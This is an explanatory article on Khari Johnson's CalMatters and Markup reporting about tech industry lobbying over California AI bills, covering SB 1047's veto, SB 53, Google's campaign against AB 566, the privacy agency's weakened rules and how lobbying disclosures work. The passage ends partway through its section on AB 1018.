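# Khari Johnson's reporting on tech industry lobbying against California AI regulation

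## Who Khari Johnson is and how lobbying on California AI bills can be traced

Khari Johnson is a technology reporter at CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California's state government. Since 2024 he has followed the state's attempts to regulate artificial intelligence and the efforts of technology companies, their investors and their trade groups to stop or weaken the bills. He has covered AI since 2016, when the technology news site VentureBeat made him the first hire for its AI channel, according to the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab at the University of Virginia, where he held a fellowship in 2024-25. He was later a senior staff writer at WIRED, then became CalMatters' first technology reporter. He also writes for The Markup, a technology newsroom that is now part of CalMatters.

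Johnson writes news rather than opinion, so his outlook shows mainly in what he investigates and whom he quotes. According to CalMatters' *Khari Johnson*, his staff biography, he started out covering AI as a consumer product but changed direction after encountering human rights abuses and extreme imbalances of power. It says he now aims to "tell stories about people harmed by AI and demand accountability." The stories that The Markup lists under his name fit that aim. One follows three men whom police falsely arrested based on face recognition, and who then fought a California bill on police use of the technology because they thought it too weak. Another covers a workers' gathering on defenses against AI and surveillance. Johnson also includes industry's side. *The Data Center Backlash Is Here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026) describes the lobbying over data centers and quotes the head of the Silicon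 Valley Leadership Group, a business association, who argued that "strong anti-AI sentiment" was driving the debate.

Much the same groups turn up in story after story:

- Large technology companies, Google and Amazon among them, lobby in their own names on some bills and leave others to their associations.
- AI developers are newer to Sacramento, the state capital. Anthropic sent its first lobbyists there in 2025.
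- Trade groups such as TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce speak for many companies at once. Critics call some of them proxies, meaning that they argue a company's case while the company itself takes no public position.
- Venture investors, such as the firm Andreessen Horowitz, put money into AI start-ups and oppose rules that they expect to burden them.
- Unions want limits on software that manages, monitors or replaces workers.
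- Civil rights and consumer groups press for rules on discrimination, privacy and prices, and sometimes turn against a bill that they find too weak.

### The path of a bill

Only a legislator can introduce a bill, but the idea, and sometimes the text, may come from outside the Legislature. The *Lobbying Manual* (2019) of the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's ethics agency, lists drafting statutes among the services that lobbying firms sell. Legislators introduce thousands of bills a year. The California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* explains that the leaders of each house send a bill to one or more policy committees, which weigh its substance and can amend it. Lobbyists meet the members and their staff, write letters and testify at the hearing. An opponent who cannot defeat a bill at this stage may instead seek amendments that make it cover fewer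 cases or require less.

A bill that survives goes to the appropriations committee, which estimates its cost. If the cost exceeds $150,000 in the Assembly, or $50,000 to $150,000 in the Senate, the committee generally places the bill on the suspense file, a list of costly bills. It announces the outcomes for these bills in a single rapid hearing twice a year. The thresholds are low for a state of California's size, and a bill that gives an agency much new work, as many AI bills do, can easily exceed them. Johnson's colleagues at CalMatters (2026) reported that in May 2026 the two committees killed 90 of 332 bills in the Senate and 169 of 637 in the Assembly. They wrote that lawmakers decide the outcomes beforehand in secret, and that the procedure lets them "appease powerful special interests without fanfare." The bills killed included one to set a special utility rate for data centers. In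 August the committees held about a quarter of another 854 bills, according to CSAC's *Legislative Update*, a bulletin from the state's association of counties.

Influence is hardest to trace at the suspense file. The chairs typically give no public reason for holding a bill, so a reporter can establish that a trade group opposed it and that it died, but very little about what connects the two. The Legislature works in two-year sessions, and a bill that a committee holds in the first year can come back in the second as a two-year bill. The bills that died in August 2026 could not come back this way because the session was already in its second year.

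Most bills need 41 yes votes on the floor of the 80-member Assembly and 21 in the 40-member Senate, so abstaining hurts a bill as much as voting no. Democrats control both houses, and CalMatters reporters (2024) who reviewed more than 1 million votes found that Democrats vote "no" less than 1% of the time. According to Editor & Publisher, Ryan Sabalow, one of those reporters, found that they almost always abstain instead, which lets them oppose a bill without leaving a record of their opposition. A lobbyist can therefore defeat a bill by persuading enough members to abstain, without getting anyone to vote no publicly.

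A bill that passes one house goes through the same process in the other, so lobbyists get each chance to influence it twice. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote on the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but almost never does. Gavin Newsom, who was governor throughout the period of Johnson's reporting covered here, vetoed 13.4% of the bills that reached him in 2025, according to CalMatters. Some of the bills he vetoes are "opposed by powerful special interests," according to a CalMatters guide carried by the radio station LAist. Legislators often reintroduce the text of a vetoed bill, especially when a well-funded lobby wants it.

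### What a lobbying disclosure contains

Lobbying on California AI bills can be traced mainly through the disclosure reports that every company or association employing lobbyists must file each quarter. Each report is due at the end of the month after the quarter closes, so the report for April to June is due on July 31. In 2026, the legislative session ended on August 31 and Newsom had until September 30 to act on bills, but the reports for July to September were not due until October 31. The public could therefore see what companies had spent in the decisive weeks only after the last bill had been decided.

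Under California's Government Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a filer reports the total it paid to each lobbying firm, the total it paid to its own lobbyists, its other payments to influence the state, and a description of its lobbying interests. The Fair Political Practices Commission tells filers to list the bills they "actively lobbied," meaning that someone spoke to an official about the bill or was instructed to do so. Companies don't list bills they only monitor. The sample form in the commission's manual, for a fictional association of care providers, lists five bills and one regulation and gives a grand total of $116,556.96, without showing how much was spent on each.

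Companies also report a single figure for lobbying the Legislature, the governor and state agencies, which combines money spent urging a veto in September with money spent lobbying committees in July. According to an analysis by Johnson's colleagues at CalMatters (2025), filers need not disclose which offices or staff members their lobbyists met, or which lobbyist worked on which bill. Advertising is slightly more visible because companies must itemize other payments of $2,500 or more and attach a code for the purpose, such as advertising or research, but the code does not identify a bill.

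Money that passes through trade groups is even harder to trace. Ordinary membership dues do not count as payments to influence legislation, so a company can help fund an association's lobbying without any of that money appearing in the company's own total. Payments for advocacy do count, but they can be reported twice, once when the company pays the association and again when the association spends the money. In 2024 the Computer & Communications Industry Association reported spending nearly $7.4 million in California, including $7 million from Google that Google had also reported. CalMatters counted a record $540 million for all lobbying in the state that year and acknowledged that the total includes an unknown amount of such double counting.

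A company's lobbying total can greatly overstate what it spent on one issue. The utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) spent $2.86 million on lobbying from April to June 2026, its second-highest quarter since 1999. As seven data center bills neared their final votes, Ortiz and Johnson reported that PG&E had spent the most on lobbying among the companies backing data center construction. But a PG&E spokesperson told them that "less than 5%" of the money concerned data centers. That is at most about $143,000, which the reporters give as the approximate amount. An even split across the seven bills would be about $20,000 each, but only the company knows the actual split.

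PG&E says the other 95% went to a "broad scope" of issues. *Disinformation Echo Chamber* (2026), a report by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that campaigns against the utilities, instead ties their record spending to a fight over what it calls a bailout. The filings don't show which account is right, nor do they confirm the 5% figure, which comes only from PG&E. The quarter's total also depends on whether it includes a further $319,890 that PG&E reported separately for proceedings before the state's Public Utilities Commission, an amount listed in a compilation of the utilities' filings back to 2019 (Consumer Watchdog, 2026). PG&E's top ranking therefore holds for its lobbying as a whole, but it isn't evidence that PG&E outspent anyone on data centers.

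California rarely audits lobbying filings. The law calls for random audits of a quarter of lobbying firms and their clients every other year, which would have meant more than 1,200 audits from 2019 to 2025. The Franchise Tax Board, the tax agency responsible for the audits, completed five, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Skirts Mandated Checks on Lobbyists Spending Millions* (2026). None of the five found wrongdoing, but they are too few to show much about the rest. The board asked for more money and staff in 2024, and Newsom's administration refused. The governor's office said in March 2026 that 22 audits of lobbying firms were under way.

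SB 459, a 2022 law not yet in force, will improve disclosure by requiring lobbying firms to identify each bill they lobbied on for each client, by number where it has one. According to the Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis*, a company that hires a new lobbying firm for $5,000 or more in the last 60 days before the Legislature adjourns will have to report it within 48 hours. Anyone who spends that much in a quarter on advertisements about a bill will have 72 hours to report the cost, the bill and the position urged. This will be the first time spending has to be reported for a named bill, but the rule covers only advertising, and lobbyists' pay will still be reported as a lump sum. The same analysis warned that the board could not be expected to audit the new reports because it was already behind on auditing existing ones.

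These rules begin one year after the Secretary of State certifies a replacement for the state's aging filing database, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *SB 1175* (2026). In June 2026 the committee expected certification by the end of the year, but in October the launch was delayed to February 16, 2027 (California Secretary of State, *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System Project Updates*). If certification comes with the launch, the first reports under SB 459 are more than a year away.

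### Digital Democracy

The filings leave out what a company wanted from a bill, so CalMatters reporters look for that elsewhere, chiefly in Digital Democracy, a public database the newsroom opened in spring 2024. It combines records that the state keeps separately: bill text, amendments and votes since 2015; hearing transcripts since January 2023; each bill's supporters and opponents; and campaign donations, gifts and sponsored travel. California Polytechnic State University built it with CalMatters from an earlier version. A former state senator and Newsom, then lieutenant governor, launched that version in 2015, according to CalMatters' *About Digital Democracy*. An AI tool scans the records and suggests stories to reporters.

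For example, CalMatters' *Chamber Of Progress* lists 43 positions the trade group has taken on bills. The group opposes AB 1018, on automated decision systems (software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as in hiring or lending), and SB 947, on employers' use of such systems. It supports SB 1159, on AI transparency and governance. The entry also shows that Sophia Quach testified on the group's behalf about SB 947 before a judiciary committee on June 30, 2026, and links to the testimony. Quarterly filings include none of this information. They list bill numbers without showing whether a group supports or opposes the bills.

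The database also has limitations. Witnesses and donors have no standard identifiers, so staff and software must work out whether similar names belong to the same person or organization, and CalMatters' *Data Sources & Methodology* says the results will always be imprecise. The listings show only a group's last recorded position, which can hide its earlier opposition to a bill if it dropped that opposition after winning an amendment. They also rely on public testimony and letters, so they don't include companies that lobby only in private meetings. The utility PacifiCorp reported spending more than $13.4 million on lobbying in 2024, much of it presumably for the rate increase it was seeking, but took no public position on any bill.

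Johnson's colleagues have used the recorded positions to estimate how often lobbying succeeds. For the 2023-24 session, CalMatters put the rate at about 60% for corporations. PG&E got the outcome it wanted on 31 of 45 bills, and two large unions did about as well, at nearly 70%. These figures measure how often outcomes matched a group's position, even if the group did nothing to bring them about. The scoring is also crude in a way that matters for AI bills, because it counts opponents as successful only if a bill fails in the Legislature. An opponent that weakens a bill until it is harmless therefore counts as having lost if the bill passes, as does every company that fought SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the Legislature passed and Newsom vetoed in 2024.

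## 2024: the fights over the AI safety bill SB 1047 and the AI discrimination bill AB 2930

California lawmakers proposed dozens of AI bills in 2024. In August, Johnson reported in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* that SB 1047 had drawn more hostility from technology companies, founders and investors than any of the others. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced it in February, and the Senate approved it 32-1 in May. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether a model could help someone attack public infrastructure, cause mass casualties or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also included protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant as an alternative to the few large companies that rent out computing power.

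The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached Governor Newsom, applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm," chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat violation, which would be up to $10 million and $30 million for a model that just met the cost threshold.

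Meta wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation," and Google wrote that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. They warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech."

The opposition grew quickly over the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists 39 supporters and 19 opponents. Nearly all the opponents are trade groups, and none is a large technology company. They include TechNet and Chamber of Progress, but also groups outside the tech industry, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. By the end of August, more than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill,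 outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. One of the bill's backers told the outlet that venture capital firms had mobilized their network of AI companies.

### Two claims against the bill

The Y Combinator letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Johnson traced this claim to a perjury clause. The bill would have required developers to submit test results to the state and made it perjury to lie about a model's design or testing. The June text required developers to certify compliance "under penalty of perjury," with the yearly certification signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that perjury in California means willfully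 stating something one knows to be false. An executive who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the claim. In an interview with one of its partners, titled *SB 1047*, the firm warned that a developer could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state. That is close to the bill's text, provided the misrepresentation was deliberate. The bill contained a criminal penalty, but not for the conduct Y Combinator described. Wiener removed the penalty in August, before the Assembly voted.

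Opponents also said that compliance costs would cripple start-ups, though very few start-ups spend enough on training a model to reach the bill's $100 million threshold. Their stronger argument was that the bill would hurt start-ups indirectly. Many start-ups build on open-source models, which developers release free for anyone to use and modify. Meta, whose open-source model Llama had been downloaded more than 300 million times, argued that developers would stop releasing such models if they could be held responsible for whatever other people did with them. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told Johnson that if the bill passed, open-source models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year.

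The Assembly committee addressed part of this objection by amending the shutdown rule to cover only copies that the developer controls, so downloaded copies would not need a kill switch. But the developer remained responsible for copies that other people modified, until the further training used nearly a third as much computing as the original training. The committee doubted that this was workable, because a small amount of further training can change a model's behavior. "It is not clear that this is possible," its staff wrote. The final bill softened the duty to "reasonable care." Meta had an obvious interest in predicting that it would withhold its models, and nobody knows whether it would have, because the law never took effect. Still, the open-source objection had a basis in the bill's text, which the jail claim mostly lacked.

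Johnson also noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about SB 1047's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers. Existing law mainly protected workers who reported illegal acts, but the bill would also have protected those who reported a dangerous model when nobody had broken a law. Google declined to comment on the protections, Meta declined to make its California policy lead available, and OpenAI pointed to an earlier statement that its own policy protects employees who raise concerns.

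Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Johnson that the bill would have prevented a safety violation he says he saw in 2022, or led someone to report it promptly. He alleges that Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. The companies may have said little about the protections only because they saw little to gain from attacking them in public, not because they accepted them.

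### Anthropic's amendments and Newsom's veto

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, offered to support the bill if Wiener made changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications and accredited auditors. He dropped it in August. The amendments also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the milder "reasonable care," and exempted anyone who spends less than $10 million adapting an existing model, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Wiener said the changes addressed "core concerns from industry leaders," as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported.

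Most of these changes weakened the bill, but the final version also required outside audits from 2026, rather than 2028 as in the June version. Developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate before release, however. The concessions won over Anthropic, which wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs." Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed.

The Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. By then its supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Service Employees International Union, and 59% of California voters backed it in one poll. The companies and eight members of the state's congressional delegation opposed it. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times, in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, that the decision on such a bill can depend on "who the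 last person on the call was." He vetoed SB 1047 on September 29.

Johnson's *Newsom Vetoes California's Bold Bid to Regulate AI* sets out Newsom's reasons for the veto and the reactions to it. Newsom found the bill both too narrow and too strict. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when cheaper ones can also do harm. This gap could give the public "a false sense of security," he wrote in a passage quoted in JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). He also objected that the bill put strict rules on large models even when people used them for basic, low-risk tasks. He wanted a law with more research behind it and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public.

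The first objection is nearly the opposite of what the start-ups had said, since a law without the $100 million threshold would have covered more of them. The second closely matches the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint in June that the bill regulated the technology and not its high-risk uses. Successful lobbying could explain the match, but so could the governor's own concern about overregulation, which he had been voicing since May. Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry."

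### AB 2930

AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a San Ramon Democrat, would have banned the use of discriminatory automated decision systems in fields such as housing, finance, insurance and health care, with a $25,000 fine for each violation. It would also have required developers to assess the effects of their systems and send the results to the state's Civil Rights Department.

AB 2930 never reached Newsom. The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment, according to a CalMatters story carried by KQED, *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New 'Code' of Conduct*. Two state agencies were already drafting rules on AI discrimination in employment, so the narrowed bill would have added little. Bauer-Kahan withdrew it in the last hours of the session and promised a stronger one, which became AB 1018 in 2025.

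Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it. OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. Unlike SB 1047, AB 2930 also drew opposition from nearly 100 companies across many industries, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating app Bumble and the drug makers Genentech and Pfizer. This was probably because SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of AI developers, while any business whose software discriminated could have been fined under AB 2930.

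Neither story identifies who asked the committee to narrow the bill. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal shelved a bill on social media harms to children after the same committee weakened it. He told Pluribus News that opponents had deliberately targeted the Senate's appropriations process. The amendments to his bill closely followed Meta's recommendations. This evidence concerns only Lowenthal's bill, though it makes a similar explanation for AB 2930 plausible.

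Observers disagreed about the session. Gerard de Graaf, who headed the European Union's office in San Francisco, praised lawmakers for passing so many AI bills and called California a leader. Veena Dubal, a law professor at UC Irvine, welcomed the bills on children and on digital copies of actors, but thought the Legislature could not pass any law that holds companies accountable more broadly. She said it seemed to have "been captured by tech companies," and that the failure of AB 2930 reflected their power.

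The outcome supports Dubal on that point. De Graaf had advised the legislators who wrote three bills that, he said, would together achieve most of what the EU's AI Act does: SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content. None became law, and he gave his praise before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But AB 3211 died even though Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, which is some evidence against the idea that large technology companies control the Legislature. Newsom did sign roughly a dozen other AI bills that month, including ones that limit election deepfakes and require disclosure of information about training data.

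### Google's record spending

Google spent more than $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, while SB 1047 and AB 2930 were being decided. Johnson's colleague Jeremia Kimelman, a data journalist at CalMatters, found that no organization had reported a larger quarterly total in a decade. Google had spent a total of $6.2 million from 2005 through 2023, according to Kimelman's chart in LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024).

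Most of this money went toward issues other than SB 1047. The California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million from Google, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association received $7 million. Both groups ran advertisements against two bills that would have made large platforms pay for news, as Kimelman and Alexei Koseff reported for CalMatters. The bills died after Google agreed to put $55 million over five years into a fund for local newsrooms. State Senator Steve Glazer, who wrote one of the bills, had estimated that his would raise $500 million a year.

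Subtracting the two payments leaves roughly $1 million for everything else on Google's filing, which lists more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies. SB 1047 was one of those bills, but how much Google spent on it is unknown. Wiener, who had an incentive to play up the lobbying against his own bill, said that Google's effort in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place more "online and on social media." CalMatters later wrote that Google "got its way" on both the media bill and AI regulation. That is accurate about the results, but the record total is much better evidence of what Google would pay to avoid a levy for news than of what it spent against AI rules.

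### SB 53, the successor

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that AI experts would advise the state on a replacement. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed the bill, was one of the three who led the resulting report. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 replaces most of SB 1047's safety obligations with disclosure requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Glassman's *California's SB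 53*. This largely resolves the complaint about start-ups, because a small company is exempt from those duties however much it spends on a model.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed once the developer posts a report |
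| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of computing cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million |

Ryan Tate, another of Johnson's colleagues at CalMatters (2025), counted SB 53 among several technology bills that became law that year in diluted form. The industry's response changed accordingly. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the bill, and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step," according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, also sponsored SB 53, with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI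 Project. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it, taking a harder line than some of the biggest AI developers.

The whistleblower protections, which the companies had written little about in 2024, also shrank. SB 1047 would have covered employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* compared drafts and found that SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Wiener accepted that limit in the first days of September 2025, shortly before the final votes. Newsom's experts had recommended covering all employees and contractors.

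Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over the risk that insiders would reveal trade secrets. Wiener's office confirmed that he had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance," but it would not say who asked for the late amendments. The Senate Rules Committee released letters in which opponents told other committees that they strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions. It withheld any correspondence with Wiener, citing an exemption that permits but does not require the Legislature to keep such records private.

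## 2025: a weakened privacy rule, Google's hidden campaign and a stalled AI discrimination bill

California lawmakers began the 2025 session with 30 bills on AI. Several of the most prominent of these brought back bills that had failed in 2024 or that Newsom had vetoed. Johnson's March article in The Markup, *California Is Considering 30 New AI Regulations. Trump Wants None*, surveys the bills and includes two very different accounts of how business shapes such legislation.

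David Evan Harris once worked on responsible AI at Meta and testified in the Legislature about AI 11 times in 2024. He said that after bills go to committee they "get revised and completely rewritten by the tech companies," which "depend on nobody watching that happen." His example was a bill to fine social media companies for harming children, apparently the one that Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal shelved in 2024.

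Matt Regan is a vice president of the Bay Area Council, which represents more than 300 companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He complained of "over engineered protections and audits" that make the technology useless. He argued that to avoid a veto, a bill has to land in a "goldilocks zone" where it protects consumers and also has the support of business leaders.

Harris and Regan describe much the same process, in which companies object and a bill shrinks, but they disagree about whether that is a scandal or ordinary compromise. Regan's advice also implies that a sponsor who concedes enough will get a law passed. That held for some of the measures below but failed badly for the AI discrimination bill, AB 1018.

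### The privacy agency's retreat

The California Privacy Protection Agency made the first big concession of the year. The regulator, which grew out of a 2018 privacy law and a 2020 ballot measure, Proposition 24, had spent more than three years drafting rules on automated decision systems. Besides covering hiring and lending software, the draft required businesses to assess the risks of behavioral advertising, which targets people using profiles of their online activity and is central to how Google, Meta and TikTok make money.

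*California regulator weakens AI rules*, a CalMatters story carried by Jefferson Public Radio, describes how the agency weakened the rule. Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's executive director, said businesses and their associations had written 90% of the comments on the draft before the agency held listening sessions around the state in 2024. Soltani later left, as did Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting. Supporters of strong rules had seen both as allies.

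In April 2025, as business groups and some legislators pressed for weaker rules, nearly 30 unions, digital rights groups and privacy groups wrote to urge the agency to keep going. About a week later, Newsom sent his own letter. He agreed with critics that the draft exceeded the agency's authority and wrote that the agency could meet its obligations under Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate." The board then voted unanimously to weaken the rules.

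The board dropped behavioral advertising and the phrase "artificial intelligence" from the draft and narrowed the definition of automated decision-making. The revised draft kept some protections for workers, students and people seeking loans, housing or health care, but only where a system decides without human involvement. Critics said a company could escape the rules by describing its software as advising a human manager. Board member Brandie Nonnecke worried that businesses would define their own risk assessments and end up "writing the exam by which they're graded."

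Agency staff estimated that the changes cut businesses' first-year compliance costs by 83%, from $834 million to $143 million. They also expected 90% of the businesses originally covered to be exempt. If both estimates are right, the savings come from covering fewer businesses, and the average cost for those still covered rises.

Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said that the drafts had grown "weaker and weaker" as industry pressure increased. The timing is consistent with her account, but also with other explanations. The agency had lost two of the draft's main defenders, and Governor Newsom had told it in writing that it was exceeding its powers. Lobbying may have prompted his letter, but some legislators shared his legal argument. The Legislature was considering its own AI bills, and they thought the agency was usurping its role.

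The board adopted the final rules on July 24, again unanimously, along with requirements for cybersecurity audits. It made no further significant changes after the last round of comments, and both industry groups and California residents criticized the result, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025). Companies have until 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. In October, Newsom cited the rules, which business had helped to narrow, when he vetoed SB 7, a broader bill on automated systems at work. He told lawmakers to see how well the agency's rules worked before they legislated on the subject, according to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (2025).

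### Google's campaign against AB 566

The same agency sponsored AB 566, a browser privacy bill that doesn't regulate AI. Johnson's most detailed account of a company lobbying through others is about this bill. Californians already had the right to tell a business not to sell or share their personal information, but they had to do so site by site. Lowenthal's bill requires browsers to offer a setting that sends the request to every site automatically. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already had such a setting, but Google's Chrome, the most widely used browser, did not.

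Johnson and his colleague Yue Stella Yu published their findings in September 2025. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* begins with Navah Hopkins, a small business owner in Rhode Island. In April, Google emailed a mailing list that included Hopkins, asking her to sign a petition against the bill, which it said would "hurt your ability to use online ads to reach customers." Hopkins thought the email was deliberately misleading because it suggested she would lose Google's advertising tools altogether.

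Google had taken no public position on AB 566. Lowenthal learned of the emails only when a reporter asked him about them. The petition, which didn't carry Google's name either, came from the Connected Commerce Council, which presents itself as a voice for small business and lists Google and Amazon as funders and partners. In 2022 the council claimed to represent 15,000 small businesses and published a directory of 5,000 members. It then took the directory down, and many of the businesses listed told Politico they had never joined.

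Some small businesses had real objections to the bill. At a press conference the council held in August, two California owners of online shops said the setting was too blunt because a customer might want to stop one kind of message but still receive discounts. They also feared that someone who had opted out could not opt back in.

By September, Google had reported spending nearly $700,000 on lobbying for the year, on AB 566 and other bills. That included almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the public opposition to AB 566, and $2,500 to TechNet, which also opposed it. Google reported no lobbying payment to the Connected Commerce Council. Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, asked what the Chamber money was for, if not AB 566. It could have been for other work, since Google had registered to lobby on 17 bills and the Chamber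 works on many more. The Chamber's spokesperson declined to answer a question about the payments, and Google did not respond to the reporters.

Google had stated a public position on only one of those 17 bills, a measure on online age verification. For the other 16, including one on algorithms that make health care decisions, voters could learn from the official record that Google was lobbying, but not what it wanted.

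The story acknowledges that "there's no telling" whether the campaign worked. Lowenthal said his office had received no signatures or messages from small business owners. But before the final vote, he amended the bill to delay it until 2027 and to protect browser makers from some liability. Both changes help Google and its competitors. Asked who wanted them, Lowenthal said only that he had taken input from "colleagues and stakeholders," and that a bill the governor has already vetoed once needs "some give-and-take."

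The story is less careful about 2024. It says Google "successfully blocked" an earlier version of the bill with the same tactic, but its evidence is an email that Google sent that year to businesses that had taken part in one of its training programs, followed by Newsom's veto. This shows that Google tried to block the bill, but Newsom said he vetoed it because it also covered mobile operating systems and because developers, rather than regulators, should settle design questions first. The 2025 bill covered only browsers. It passed the Legislature on the day the story came out, and Newsom signed it in October, so Chrome will need the setting from January 2027.

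Edward Walker, a UCLA sociologist who studies how companies mobilize their customers, told the reporters that the tactic can backfire when those customers don't share the company's view. Hopkins is an example. The reporters learned of the campaign partly because people on Google's mailing lists objected to it.

### Advertising against the chatbot bills

Trade groups worked more openly against two bills on companion chatbots, AI programs that act as a friend or romantic partner. The main account is *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), written for the news site Tech Policy Press. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering such chatbots to children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging suicide. The milder SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, requires companies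 to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

The American Innovators Network, a new coalition of start-ups led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, bought more than 90 digital ads aimed at California politics over three months, for just over $50,000. It used more than two dozen to attack AB 1064, claiming the bill would "hurt classrooms," and dozens more to attack another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. TechNet spent about $10,000 on ads against AB 1064. Lima-Strong found these figures in Meta's ad library, so they exclude what the groups spent elsewhere. The recorded spending is far less than the millions Google gave trade groups in 2024.

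The groups spent more on lobbying itself. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000, the Computer & Communications Industry Association $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. On the other side, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media reported about $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The industry groups outspent them roughly five to one, though all these totals also cover other bills.

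Several trade groups opposed both bills at first, but came to prefer SB 243 to AB 1064 after Padilla made concessions, such as dropping outside audits and exempting some video games and smart speakers. Common Sense, the Tech Oversight Project and the state's pediatricians withdrew their support days before the final vote. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Padilla had worked out the late amendments with Newsom's office.

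Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, though the American Innovators Network had asked him to veto both. He said AB 1064 was so broad that it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, and Chamber of Progress had made a similar argument. Regan and Harris could each cite SB 243 equally well in support of their views.

### AB 1018

AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's third attempt in three years to regulate automated decision systems, after AB 2930 failed in 2024. It applied to businesses and government agencies that use software to help decide who gets a job, an apartment, a loan, medical care or public benefits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) describes the bill as it stood that September. Developers would have had to assess each system every year, including for bias. Organizations using the software would have had to tell people about it before and after a decision, let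 them correct wrong information and let them appeal. Public prosecutors and state agencies could have sought up to $25,000 per violation.

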